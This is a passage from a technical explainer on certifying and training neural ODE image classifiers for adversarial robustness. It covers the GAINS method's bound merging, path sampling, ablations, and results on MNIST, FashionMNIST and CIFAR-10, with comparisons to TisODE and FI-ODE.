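This constant equals the larger of the two original bounds at both ends of the interval. At the midpoint, $z = 0$, both original bounds are 1, so the merged bound is 0.5 too high. Averaging the two bounds would give 1, which is too low at both ends.

For lower bounds, the identity is $\min(l^1, l^2) = l^1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(l^1 - l^2)$. Because of the minus sign, this merge also uses the ReLU's upper line. Verifiers can often tighten their results by optimising the slope of the lower line, as *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) explains, but CURLS never uses that line, so there is no slope to optimise.

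### How much precision CURLS gives up

With only two bounds to merge, CURLS is optimal by the measure Zeqiri and colleagues chose, the volume under the merged bound. Over a box, this volume is the box's volume times the bound's value at the centre, so the best valid bound is the one with the lowest value there. The difference $u^2 - u^1$ reaches its minimum $l$ and maximum $u$ at two opposite corners of the box. Any valid bound must be at least $u^1$ at the first corner and at least $u^1 + u$ at the second. Because the bound is linear, its value at the centre is the average of its values at these corners, so it must exceed $u^1$ at the centre by at least $u/2$. The CURLS bound exceeds it by exactly $u/2$.

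Merging more than two bounds can lose precision, and the order of merging matters. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, with the three upper bounds $z_1$, $-z_1$ and $z_2$. Merging $z_1$ with $-z_1$ first gives the constant 1. Since $z_2$ never exceeds 1, the final bound is also 1, which is the best possible. Merging $z_1$ with $z_2$ first gives $1 + \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2)$, and merging that with $-z_1$ gives $1.5 + 0.125z_1 + 0.375z_2$, which is 50% higher at $z_1 = z_2 = 0$.

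Zeqiri and colleagues compared CURLS with a linear-programming baseline on random sets of four bounds in 5 to 100 dimensions. They chose bounds that pointed in similar directions within each set (average cosine similarity between 0.975 and 0.99), because in practice all four would describe the same relation. The baseline could not check every corner either, so it first solved the linear program for a random sample of $8d$ corners. Where the solution fell below one of the original bounds, it added the worst corner and 39 random variations of it, then solved the program again. If the solution was still invalid after 50 rounds, it raised the whole function by the largest remaining violation.

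The baseline found tighter bounds in up to about 75 dimensions, but it took around 100,000 times as long as CURLS. In higher dimensions, CURLS was faster and its bounds were tighter. The baseline's final correction probably explains its looser bounds, because raising a function everywhere to repair a violation at one corner adds a lot of volume. Certifying one image involves several hundred of these problems in up to 512 dimensions, far beyond the range where the baseline had an advantage.

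The test may be harder on CURLS than its use in the graph. A vertex has at most three successors, so if the verifier merges the bounds at each vertex before going further back, it never combines more than three at a time, and with two successors the result is optimal. However, the random bounds did not come from trained networks, and a small volume does not guarantee that the verifier can certify more images.

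### Why the result is sound

Soundness follows by induction, in the order in which the verifier builds the graph. The bounds at the first vertex contain every state that the permitted images can produce. Suppose the bounds at some vertex contain every state the solver can be in when it arrives there. Then the interval for $\delta$ contains every error that the solver could compute at that vertex. Each decision that the solver could make therefore has an edge, and the bounds at the end of that edge contain the resulting states. Merging only widens these bounds. So the bounds at the final vertex contain every possible output of the ODE block.

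Any single trajectory leaves each vertex along one edge, and the linear bounds obtained through that edge hold for it. The merged upper bound is at least as high everywhere on the box, so it also holds. Unlike GoTube's estimates from random samples, this guarantee is deterministic, as Zeqiri and colleagues state in their code's instructions.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A rigorous implementation would round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. According to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, few neural network verifiers rigorously account for rounding errors. GAINS runs in PyTorch, whose ordinary operations round to the nearest representable number.

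Rounding changes the output of most networks only slightly, but it can change whether an adaptive solver accepts a step. If the verifier's upper bound on $\delta$ is 0.9999999, the verifier concludes that the solver never rejects the step. The deployed program might compute 1.0000001 for some altered image, reject the step, and follow a trajectory that is missing from the graph. This must be rare, and the final states would probably still be close, but the certificate does not cover it.

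### Where the bounds become loose

Loose bounds on $\delta$ make the verifier track trajectories that the solver can never follow, and this happens easily in the running example. There, $\delta$ is a sum over 512 numbers, divided by the tolerance of 0.005. The verifier can rule out a rejection only if the upper bounds on the differences between the two proposals add up to at most 0.005, or about 0.00001 per number. When the solver halves its step, the true difference shrinks by a factor of about 32 for dopri5, but the interval bound tends to shrink much more slowly because it treats the evaluations of $g$ as independent and does not account for the near-cancellation of their errors. The verifier may therefore follow a series of rejections down to very small steps that the solver would not take for any image.

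These unnecessary trajectories widen the bounds at the vertices where they join real ones, which widens the interval for the next $\delta$ and can cause further splitting. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that their graphs contain many such trajectories. But these trajectories cannot explain all of the splitting, because the attack on step sizes changed the actual trajectory for most images.

Merging also discards relations between the numbers in a state. If one trajectory arrives at $(0, 0)$ and another at $(1, 1)$, the merged intervals cover the whole unit square, including $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Linear bounds keep more of these relations because the verifier substitutes back along the edges instead of restarting from the box at each vertex. But the lines that bound each ReLU in the dynamics network depend on the ranges stored in the graph, so loose boxes also loosen the linear bounds.

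To reduce the looseness, GAINS combines intervals and linear bounds that use the usual choice of slope with two more sets of linear bounds, one with every lower slope set to 0 and one with every lower slope set to 1. The Euler step from the introduction, $z' = z - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1)$, illustrates the benefit. If $z$ lies in $[0, 0.9]$, the ReLU's input lies in $[-1, 0.8]$, and the usual rule sets the slope to 0, which gives $z' \le z \le 0.9$. A slope of 1 gives $z' \le 0.5$, which is the true maximum. The usual rule gives a looser bound here because it minimises the error of each ReLU in isolation, not the error of the whole expression.

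No combination of these bounds is enough for every network. GAINS also handles time-series forecasting models, whose integration times are longer than the image classifier's. Zeqiri and colleagues warn users of their code that they expect certifying these models to fail after standard training, because the computation overflows.

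## Certified training through the solver

Certified training of a layered network computes bounds for every training image. For a neural ODE, this would require a trajectory graph for every image in every epoch (pass through the data), or six million graphs for 60,000 images and 100 epochs. The graphs would also be largest early in training, when the bounds on the error $\delta$ are too loose to rule out many of the solver's decisions. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore propagate intervals along only a few paths during training and use the full graph only for verification.

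### Sampling paths around the clean one

The sampling starts with interval bounds on $z(0)$ and performs abstract solver steps. As long as the bounds on $\delta$ allow only one decision, the sampled path matches the clean path, the trajectory of the unaltered image. When the bounds allow several decisions, the procedure picks one at random, records the split as a checkpoint, and continues to the end time. It then returns to a checkpoint to sample another path, and stops once it has $\kappa$ paths or no checkpoints remain.

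The random choice depends on how far the sampled path has diverged from the clean path. Zeqiri and colleagues score each decision as 0 for rejecting a step, 1 for keeping the step size and 2 for doubling it. They subtract the score of the clean path's decision at its nearest vertex from each score, and call the running total the location index. The index is positive when the sampled path has been taking longer steps than the clean path and negative when it has been taking shorter ones. The index and a parameter $q$ determine the probabilities of this choice.

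| Location index | Reject and halve | Keep | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, or zero where the clean path halves | $1-2q$ | $q$ | $q$ |
| Zero where the clean path keeps its step size | $q$ | $1-2q$ | $q$ |
| Negative, or zero where the clean path doubles | $q$ | $q$ | $1-2q$ |

For example, suppose the clean path keeps a step size of $1/4$ throughout, $q = 0.15$, and the bounds allow all three decisions everywhere. At $(0, 1/4)$, the sampled path keeps its step size with probability 0.7 and doubles it with probability 0.15. If it doubles, it moves to $(1/4, 1/2)$ and its index becomes $2 - 1 = 1$. With probability 0.7, it then rejects the next step and returns to the clean path at $(1/4, 1/4)$ with an index of 0.

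During training, $q$ rises from 0.15 to 0.33, where the three decisions are almost equally likely. This spreads the samples over the whole graph, but some trajectories are still more likely than others. In the graph of nine trajectories from the previous section, choosing evenly at every split would give the shortest trajectory a probability of $1/4$ and the longest a probability of $1/32$.

To choose where to resume, the procedure takes the checkpoint $C$ with the highest value of

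$$\tfrac12\,|n_C - \bar n| \;-\; |V_C| \;-\; \sigma_C .$$

Here $n_C$ is the location index at the checkpoint, $\bar n$ is the average index of the paths collected so far, and $|V_C|$ is the number of vertices before the checkpoint. Zeqiri and colleagues do not define $\sigma_C$, but it is probably the number of branches already explored from the checkpoint. The first term favours parts of the graph that the sample has missed, and the other two favour early checkpoints. Early checkpoints usually score highest, because a difference of two in the index offsets only one vertex. If $\bar n = 0$, for instance, a checkpoint after one vertex with an index of 0 scores $-1$ before subtracting $\sigma_C$, while a checkpoint after four vertices with an index of 3 scores $-2.5$.

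### The loss

Let $\varepsilon'$ be the current radius, which grows from 0 to the training radius $\varepsilon_t$. The loss for an image $x$ of class $c$ is

$$\Big(1 - \omega_1 \frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon_t}\Big)\, \mathcal{L}(f(x), c) \;+\; \omega_1 \frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon_t}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} \;+\; \omega_2 \sum_j (u_j - l_j), \qquad \omega_1 = \tfrac23,\quad \omega_2 = 0.01 .$$

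The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The robust term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}$, is the same loss computed from the intervals at the end of the sampled paths, after they pass through pooling and the linear layer. The third term penalises the width of the output intervals. At the start, the ordinary loss has all the weight. Halfway to the full radius, the ordinary and robust terms have weights of $2/3$ and $1/3$, and at the full radius they have weights of $1/3$ and $2/3$. Keeping a third of the weight on the ordinary loss discourages solutions with tight bounds but poor accuracy.

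There are several ways to combine the intervals from $\kappa$ paths. The "worst case" method merges them into one box containing them all, and the "average" method takes the mean of their endpoints. The "stack" method treats each path's box as a separate training example, so a batch of 512 images can produce 4,096 boxes when $\kappa = 8$. Zeqiri and colleagues describe merging in their training procedure, but their main FashionMNIST results almost exactly match those for stacking, so the published networks probably used stacking.

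### Why a low training loss proves nothing

The GAINS training loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Even with merged boxes, it can be too low, because an altered image may follow a path that the procedure did not sample and have a higher loss there. It can also be too high, because the intervals along each sampled path include states that no altered image produces.

A robust loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ therefore doesn't certify the image, although it would for a layered network. Stacking takes the loss further from a bound because it averages over paths. If the robust loss is 0.2 along one path and 1.0 along another, the average of 0.6 is below the threshold even though the loss along the second path is above it. Training also uses a different first step size from the deployed solver, so the sampled paths may not belong to the graph that the verifier later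 builds. The guarantee comes only from that graph, after training.

However, a training loss can be useful without being a bound. SABR, a certified training method for layered networks, leaves out part of the permitted region by propagating smaller boxes. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) notes that this is unsound as an estimate of robustness, yet it improves both ordinary and certified accuracy because smaller boxes accumulate less error. GAINS instead leaves out some of the solver's paths.

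### The training schedule

Training starts with a 50-epoch warm-up, in which the solver takes two fixed Euler steps of $1/2$. Between epochs 10 and 40, the radius grows from 0 to $1/255$. The main training then runs for 100 epochs with the controlled adaptive solver, and the radius starts again from 0. In the code that ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published, the user must run the two stages in order as separate commands.

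| Main training epochs | Radius | Paths per image ($\kappa$) | $q$ at the end | $1-2q$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | growing | up to 2 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 26–50 | growing | up to 4 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 51–65 | reaches $\varepsilon_t$ at epoch 60 | up to 8 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 66–100 | constant | up to 4 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains why certified training of layered networks should not begin at the full radius. With standard initial weights, each layer widens the intervals by an average factor of about $\tfrac14\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs per neuron. In one of the paper's fully connected layers, with 32,768 inputs, this factor was 45. Training on such wide intervals can diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution.

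The factors are smaller in the running example, but they compound. A neuron in the dynamics network has about 200 uncertain inputs on average, because most positions in the $4 \times 4$ grid are on its edge. With PyTorch's default initial weights, each convolution and its ReLU widen the intervals about threefold, so one evaluation of $g$ widens them about ninefold. An Euler step of $1/2$ adds half of that to the state's width, which makes it about 5.5 times as wide. Two steps give a factor of about 30 before any training. Starting with the adaptive solver could widen the intervals much more, because most of the evaluations of $g$ within a dopri5 step build on earlier ones.

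The Euler warm-up also avoids splitting, because its step size is fixed. When training switches to the adaptive solver, the network can already classify images and keep its bounds tight at a small radius. Gradually increasing the radius a second time keeps the early intervals for $\delta$ narrow, so the sampled paths are less likely to exist only because the bounds are loose. Zeqiri and colleagues take the gradual radius schedule from the auto_LiRPA library. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), for example, also uses this schedule, over 80 epochs for layered networks.

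Gradually increasing the radius is not always enough. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) trained a layered network on MNIST for a radius of 0.4, increasing the radius 2.5 times faster than the original interval method. Training failed to converge until they added a penalty on the squared width of the intervals at every layer. On CIFAR-10 at $4/255$, the verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs even with the original schedule, while the ordinary test error fell to 20%. With the penalty, the verified error fell steadily. The GAINS penalty covers only the output intervals, but every solver step uses the same dynamics network, so the penalty still acts on the weights that widen the intervals during the solve.

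Penalising width risks producing dead neurons, whose ReLU outputs zero for every permitted input. Shi and colleagues found that interval training favours these neurons because they have the tightest bounds. If all the final ReLUs of the running example's dynamics network died, $g$ would be zero and the ODE block would pass its input on unchanged, making it easy to certify but useless. This did not happen in the MNIST networks, where the attack on step sizes succeeded on most images. With $g = 0$, $\delta$ would always be 0 and no attack could change the solver's steps. Some of the neurons may still be dead, and Zeqiri and colleagues do not report how many.

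Longer integration times need further precautions. For their time-series models, Zeqiri and colleagues sampled only one path and perturbed only the first tenth of each series initially, then gradually extended the perturbation to the whole series. In their robotics work, Shen and Chou lengthened the prediction horizon during training while gradually reducing the radius. The image classifier always integrates from 0 to 1, so varying the radius is more natural than varying the integration time.

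### What the ablations show

Zeqiri and colleagues varied the sampling on FashionMNIST with a training radius of 0.16. The table gives means and standard deviations on the first 1,000 test images. By default, they stack the paths, raise $q$ from 0.15 to 0.33, and sample 2, 4 or 8 paths depending on the epoch.

| Change from the default | Unaltered | Certified, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Certified, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ |
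|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 ± 1.7% | 61.2 ± 2.7% | 54.8 ± 4.1% |
| Average the paths' bounds | 71.0 ± 0.4% | 60.0 ± 1.4% | 52.8 ± 0.9% |
| Merge the paths' bounds (worst case) | 69.0 ± 1.5% | 57.9 ± 2.1% | 50.9 ± 2.1% |
| Raise $q$ from 0.15 to 0.40 | 68.1 ± 2.6% | 56.4 ± 4.6% | 49.6 ± 5.2% |
| Keep $q$ at 0.15 | 70.8 ± 1.2% | 60.1 ± 0.7% | 53.6 ± 0.6% |
| Keep $q$ at 0.33 | 68.5 ± 0.7% | 57.8 ± 1.8% | 50.9 ± 2.9% |
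| One path, sampled | 69.0 ± 1.6% | 57.8 ± 3.0% | 51.0 ± 3.7% |
| One path, always the clean one | 71.5 ± 1.5% | 60.7 ± 1.2% | 54.1 ± 1.0% |
| 2, 4 or 8 paths, including the clean one | 70.7 ± 1.5% | 60.2 ± 1.8% | 53.2 ± 1.6% |
| Always four paths | 71.8 ± 0.9% | 62.2 ± 1.0% | 54.7 ± 1.5% |
| Always four paths, including the clean one | 69.9 ± 2.0% | 59.2 ± 2.6% | 53.4 ± 3.9% |

Of the three ways to combine paths, merging comes closest to a true worst-case bound but had the lowest certified accuracy. Zeqiri and colleagues attribute this to lost gradient information. When paths are merged, only the paths that set a neuron's lowest and highest values receive a gradient through its interval. They think stacking works best because it acts like a larger batch and gives better gradient estimates.

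They also offer an explanation for the effect of $q$. Sampling evenly from the start may spend too much training on paths that exist only because the bounds are loose, while staying near the clean path at first tightens the bounds and removes many of these paths. Later, training has to cover the rest of the graph. The accuracies fit this account, although it's surprising that ending at 0.40 instead of 0.33 lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.15 by 5.2 points. At $q = 0.40$, the sampler returns towards the clean path with probability only 0.2, so it favours moving away from it, but this setting also has the largest spread between runs.

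The spread makes all of these rankings uncertain. At radius 0.15, the default's standard deviation of 4.1 points is larger than its lead over nine of the ten alternatives. Training only on the clean path comes within 0.7 points of the default. If each mean comes from three runs, as in the main experiments, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the results are compatible with no benefit from sampling several paths and with an advantage of three or four points. Always sampling four paths looks slightly better than the single clean path at radius 0.1 (62.2% against 60.7%), but three runs would be too few to establish a difference of that size.

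One path might be enough because every path applies the same dynamics network, so weights that keep the intervals narrow along the clean path should also help on nearby paths. By that reasoning, including the clean path among several should do no harm, but it lowered the mean accuracy in both comparisons, although that may also be noise.

Zeqiri and colleagues trained on all the training images, leaving none for validation, and evaluated the ablations on the same 1,000 test images as the main results. If they chose the default from these comparisons, its reported accuracy is slightly inflated. Using only the single clean path would have cut the interval computation in the ODE block by up to three quarters, because the default schedule allows an average of 4.1 paths per image over the 100 epochs.

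## What certified training achieved on images

Zeqiri and colleagues trained the running example's classifier on MNIST and FashionMNIST in three ways: on unaltered images, on adversarial examples, and on interval bounds with GAINS. For the adversarial baseline, they attacked each training image with ten iterations of PGD, at a radius that grew to 0.11 over the first 65 of 100 epochs. They repeated each kind of training three times with different random seeds.

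Zeqiri and colleagues evaluated every network on the first 1,000 test images. They measured attacked accuracy with 200 iterations of PGD and certified accuracy with the full trajectory graph. Each radius limits the change to every pixel (ℓ∞), and altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can only get lighter, which halves their range. The table gives mean percentages over the three runs.

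| Data and training | Unaltered | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Attacked, ε = 0.15 | Certified, ε = 0.15 | Attacked, ε = 0.2 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial, ε_t = 0.11 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, GAINS, ε_t = 0.11 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 84.0 | 47.2 | 21.4 | 0.2 |
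| MNIST, GAINS, ε_t = 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| FashionMNIST, standard | 88.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| FashionMNIST, adversarial, ε_t = 0.11 | 80.9 | 70.2 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 | – | – |
| FashionMNIST, GAINS, ε_t = 0.11 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 21.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| FashionMNIST, GAINS, ε_t = 0.16 | 71.5 | 64.0 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 | – | – |

The 61.2% comes from the training ablations, which used the same settings. Standard deviations between runs are below 4.5 points, except for the 47.2% on MNIST (7.9 points) and the 21.1% on FashionMNIST (5.9 points). They do not include the error from using only 1,000 test images, which adds a standard error of about 1 point at 89% accuracy and 1.6 points at 55%.

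At ε = 0.1, an attacker can change every pixel by up to 25 of the 255 grey levels. Against this attacker, the MNIST networks trained with GAINS at radius 0.11 have a true robust accuracy between 89.0% and 91.5%, so it is unknown whether an attack could succeed for only about 25 images in 1,000. The true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks could be anywhere from 0% to 95.4%.

### How 95.4% and 0% can both be right

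On the adversarially trained MNIST networks, PGD found no adversarial example for about 954 of the 1,000 images, but the verifier could not prove any of them robust. Its bounds may have been too loose.

Suppose the correct logit leads the next one by 5, and no permitted alteration can reduce this lead by more than 2. The image is then robust. But the verifier can prove this only if its own bound on the reduction is below 5, so it can overestimate the reduction by a factor of at most 2.5. One dopri5 step in the running example passes through about twelve convolutions. If each of them made the bounds twice as loose, the factors would multiply to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and the verifier would have to allow for a reduction of 8,192. If each convolution added only 5%, the total factor would be $1.05^{12} \approx 1.8$, and the bound of 3.6 would be good enough for a proof. (This is a simplification,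 since the solver also scales the results by the step size and adds them to the state.)

Adversarial training does nothing to keep these factors small, because it uses one altered version of each image at a time, and the loss on that version doesn't depend on how wide the verifier's intervals are.

The 0% therefore depends on the verifier as well as the networks. α,β-CROWN splits undecided cases into smaller ones, but GAINS only computes one set of bounds per image, so a more precise verifier might prove some of these images robust. For now, the only evidence that adversarially trained neural ODEs are robust comes from testing them with attacks.

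### Which networks are more robust

Attacked and certified accuracy can prove that one network is more robust than another only if the first network's certified accuracy is higher than the second's attacked accuracy. GAINS meets this condition when compared with adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.2, where its certified accuracy is 79.7% and adversarial training's attacked accuracy is 59.4%. It also does so on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.15, where the figures are 55.0% and 47.1%, although variation between runs makes that result less certain.

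However, adversarial training used a radius of only 0.11 in both cases, while certified training used 0.22 and 0.16. Adversarial training at the larger radii might have closed the gap, but Zeqiri and colleagues do not report that experiment.

At ε = 0.1, where both methods trained at the same radius, adversarial training has higher accuracy under PGD attack than certified training on both datasets (95.4% against 91.5%, and 70.2% against 65.7%). If PGD is close to the worst case, the adversarially trained networks are more robust, but nobody can prove that they are.

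The PGD results may overestimate robust accuracy, because Zeqiri and colleagues evaluated classification only with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. They did not use the CW or SPSA attacks that Huang, Yu and colleagues used in 2020 to show PGD's failures on adaptive solvers. This matters little for the GAINS networks, because the certificates limit the overestimate to 2.5 points on MNIST and 3.2 on FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1, but there is no such limit for the adversarially trained networks.

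### Why accuracy on unaltered images falls

Zeqiri and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on unaltered images moderate. On MNIST, accuracy falls from 98.8% with standard training to 95.5% with certified training at a radius of 0.11 and 91.8% at 0.22. On FashionMNIST, it falls by 13.5 percentage points at a training radius of 0.11 and 17.1 points at 0.16.

Part of this loss comes from robustness itself. A network that must give the same answer across a whole region can't use fine details that an attacker could erase, and some classes of clothing differ mainly in such details. Adversarial training has the same limitation, and on FashionMNIST it is 7.7 points less accurate than standard training. Certified training loses a further 5.8 points. On MNIST, adversarial training doesn't measurably reduce accuracy, so almost all of certified training's loss there seems to come from making the network's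 robustness provable. This division is approximate because GAINS also keeps a third of the training weight on unaltered images, while the adversarial baseline trains only on attacked ones.

The interval bounds are a plausible cause of the additional loss. They include combinations of values that no altered image can produce, and the training loss penalises the network for its output on those combinations too. Training may then remove a useful feature just because its interval is wide. *Understanding Certified Training* (2023) explains that newer methods for layered networks reduce this over-regularisation by estimating the worst-case loss more precisely, without guaranteeing an upper bound. GAINS samples only some of the solver's paths, but it propagates the full interval for every pixel along each one, so the over-regularisation remains.

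### Choosing the training radius

All the GAINS networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST were trained at a radius slightly above the certified radius: 0.11 for 0.1, 0.16 for 0.15 and 0.22 for 0.2. Gowal and colleagues had found that such a margin can help layered networks. Its benefit for neural ODEs is unknown, because GAINS had no networks trained at exactly the certified radius on these datasets for comparison.

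Doubling the training radius from 0.11 to 0.22 lowered certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 only slightly, from 89.0% to 86.8% on MNIST and from 62.5% to 61.2% on FashionMNIST. Both differences could be noise. On MNIST, the standard deviations were 1.1 and 2.0 points, with three runs each. Accuracy on unaltered images fell more clearly, by 3.7 points on MNIST and 3.6 on FashionMNIST. Certified accuracy fell less because the verifier certifies a slightly larger share of the images that the network with the larger training radius classifies correctly (94.6% against 93.2% on MNIST).

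Training at too small a radius is far more damaging. The certified accuracy of the MNIST networks trained at radius 0.11 falls from 89.0% at ε = 0.1 to 47.2% at 0.15 and 0.2% at 0.2. Much of the fall at 0.15 may be due to loose bounds, because PGD still fails on 84.0% of the images, leaving 37% neither certified nor successfully attacked. At 0.2, most of the networks' robustness is gone, since accuracy under PGD attack is only 21.4%.

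This is probably because training keeps most ReLU inputs on one side of zero for all alterations up to the training radius. Beyond that radius, more ReLU inputs can have either sign, which loosens the bounds and makes more step-size decisions possible for the solver.

Surprisingly, the adversarially trained MNIST networks have 59.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2, compared with 21.4% for the GAINS networks trained at the same radius. Certified training doesn't seem to give robustness well beyond the training radius.

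### The comparison with TisODE

Zeqiri and colleagues also attacked a pre-trained TisODE model that Yan and colleagues published. The table includes the adversarially trained neural ODE as well, a useful reference because it has the same architecture as the GAINS network.

| MNIST network | Parameters | Unaltered | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Attacked, ε = 0.15 | Attacked, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
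| TisODE | 141,130 | 99.3% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 55.5% |
| Adversarial training, ε_t = 0.11 | 45,866 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 88.3% | 59.4% |
| GAINS, ε_t = 0.22 | 45,866 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% |

At ε = 0.2, GAINS leads TisODE by 29 points in attacked accuracy with a third of the parameters. The GAINS networks' certified accuracy of 79.7% is also far above TisODE's attacked accuracy of 55.5%, so a weak attack can't explain the lead. At ε = 0.15, their certified accuracy of 83.7% is again higher than TisODE's attacked accuracy, which is 78.6%. At ε = 0.1, TisODE has the higher attacked accuracy, but it is unclear which method is more robust.

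But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certified training. Yan and colleagues did not design TisODE for a particular perturbation radius, while GAINS trained specifically for radii up to 0.22. The two networks also differ in size, architecture and solver, and the TisODE results come from a single model.

In the reference row, ordinary adversarial training used the small architecture and half the GAINS network's training radius. It still had higher attacked accuracy than TisODE at all three radii and almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, so TisODE's larger size didn't give it an advantage. The training radius, however, matters a great deal. If Zeqiri and colleagues had used their GAINS networks with training radius 0.11 for this comparison, TisODE would have led at ε = 0.2, with 55.5% against 21.4%.

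### Intervals, linear bounds and their combination

To see what each type of bound contributes, Zeqiri and colleagues certified their FashionMNIST networks with intervals alone, linear bounds alone, and the usual GAINS combination of both, using a trajectory graph each time. The combination certified the most images in every setting, followed by linear bounds and then intervals.

The combination had to do at least as well as intervals alone, because it includes them at every neuron. The more informative result is that linear bounds alone did better than intervals alone, even though GAINS had trained these networks to have tight interval bounds. Training on the loosest bounds and verifying with tighter ones therefore works for neural ODEs too. Zeqiri and colleagues also take the result as evidence for CURLS, the method that merges linear bounds where the solver's paths split. The experiment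 supports this only indirectly, because it compares linear bounds with intervals, not CURLS with another way of merging.

Interval propagation can still tighten linear bounds. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between $-1$ and 2. The usual linear lower bound is then a line of slope 1, which allows the output to be as low as $-1$. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The dynamics network ends in a ReLU, so a negative lower bound on its output would let the verifier's lower bound on the state decrease, although the solution of the differential equation can't.

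In a second experiment, Zeqiri and colleagues measured the tightness of the verifier's bounds directly. For the first 1,000 FashionMNIST images at ε = 0.15, they compared the bounds on the differences between logits with the worst differences PGD could find. The true worst case lies between the two, so the verifier's bounds are off by at most the gap between them. Combining the bounds made this gap clearly smaller.

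### A very small radius on CIFAR-10

Zeqiri and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 to test whether GAINS scales to colour photographs, using a radius of 0.001 for both training and certification. The network classified 60.8% of the first 1,000 test images correctly. Its attacked accuracy was 57.6% and its certified accuracy was 57.1%, so the verifier left about five images undecided. Zeqiri and colleagues consider this result evidence that GAINS scales.

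A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. It is an eighth of 2/255, a common radius for certification on CIFAR-10, and a hundredth of the smallest radius in the MNIST experiments. Stored images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change to one colour value of one pixel moves the image by $1/255 \approx 0.0039$, which is well outside the certified region. A classifier that receives ordinary image files is therefore trivially robust at this radius, and its robust accuracy equals its accuracy on unaltered images. The certificate is informative only about changes that happen after the file is loaded, such as small numerical differences in preprocessing.

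The accuracy of 60.8% is also low. Several neural ODE classifiers in the earlier attack studies reached about 90% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although those were larger networks. Zeqiri and colleagues do not give a result for standard training of their network on CIFAR-10, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from certified training and how much from the small architecture. They report only one model, so we also don't know how much the result varies between runs.

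The experiment shows that the method can process larger inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, about four times as many as an MNIST image, and the same two convolutions would reduce it to a state of 800 numbers instead of 512. But the experiment provides no evidence that GAINS can certify colour images at a radius where an attack is possible.

### Running times and later work

Zeqiri and colleagues published no certification times. They name their hardware, a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and give a formula for how the number of solver steps grows, but these aren't enough to calculate the time per image. The instructions published with their code contain no times either, and there does not seem to be a thesis or follow-up report that gives them. They may have evaluated only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images because certification is slow, but running 200 iterations of PGD through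 an adaptive solver is also slow and could be the reason.

Measuring the times and checking the accuracies would be fairly easy and require no retraining, because the published files include the trained networks for all three seeds, the attack and certification scripts, and precomputed bounds for the tightness experiment. However, no work from 2024 to October 2026 appears to have reproduced the GAINS image results or improved on them for a neural ODE with an adaptive solver. Every figure in this section therefore comes from the group that developed the method.

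FI-ODE (Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) certifies image classifiers against changes of limited Euclidean length (ℓ2). Its percentages aren't comparable with those of GAINS, which limits the change to each pixel. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 produces a Euclidean change of $0.1 \cdot \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. A certificate for Euclidean radius 0.1 would guarantee a per-pixel radius of only about 0.0036.

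In *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function* (2023), Yang, Jia and colleagues train neural ODE classifiers with barrier functions, which mark out a region that the state should not leave. They derive a generalisation guarantee with the scenario approach, a statistical method that uses sampled cases to bound the probability of failure on new ones. GAINS instead gives deterministic proofs for individual images.

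More recent work has focused on verifying neural ODEs rather than training them for certification. Sayed (2026), in a poster on his doctoral research, lists two papers from 2025. One formally bounds the error between a neural ODE and a residual network, so a proof about one model could also apply to the other. The second computes reachable sets using mixed monotonicity, which is faster but gives somewhat looser sets.

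## Certificates from Lyapunov functions and Lipschitz bounds

GAINS bounds every path the solver might take. Another approach checks only which way the state moves at the border between correct and incorrect answers. If the dynamics push the state towards the correct class everywhere along that border, no trajectory can cross to the incorrect side, however long the integration runs. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *FI-ODE*, mainly to certify a controller that keeps a segway upright, but also to certify image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

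### A region the state cannot leave

In the running example, the image determines the starting state. In FI-ODE, all images share one starting state, and the image is a second input to the dynamics network:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = f(\eta, x), \qquad \eta(0) = \left(\tfrac1n, \dots, \tfrac1n\right).$$

The state $\eta$ has one entry for each of the $n$ classes. The entries are never negative and always sum to 1, so the state stays in the probability simplex, which is bounded. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry at time $T$.

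For an image of class $y$, let

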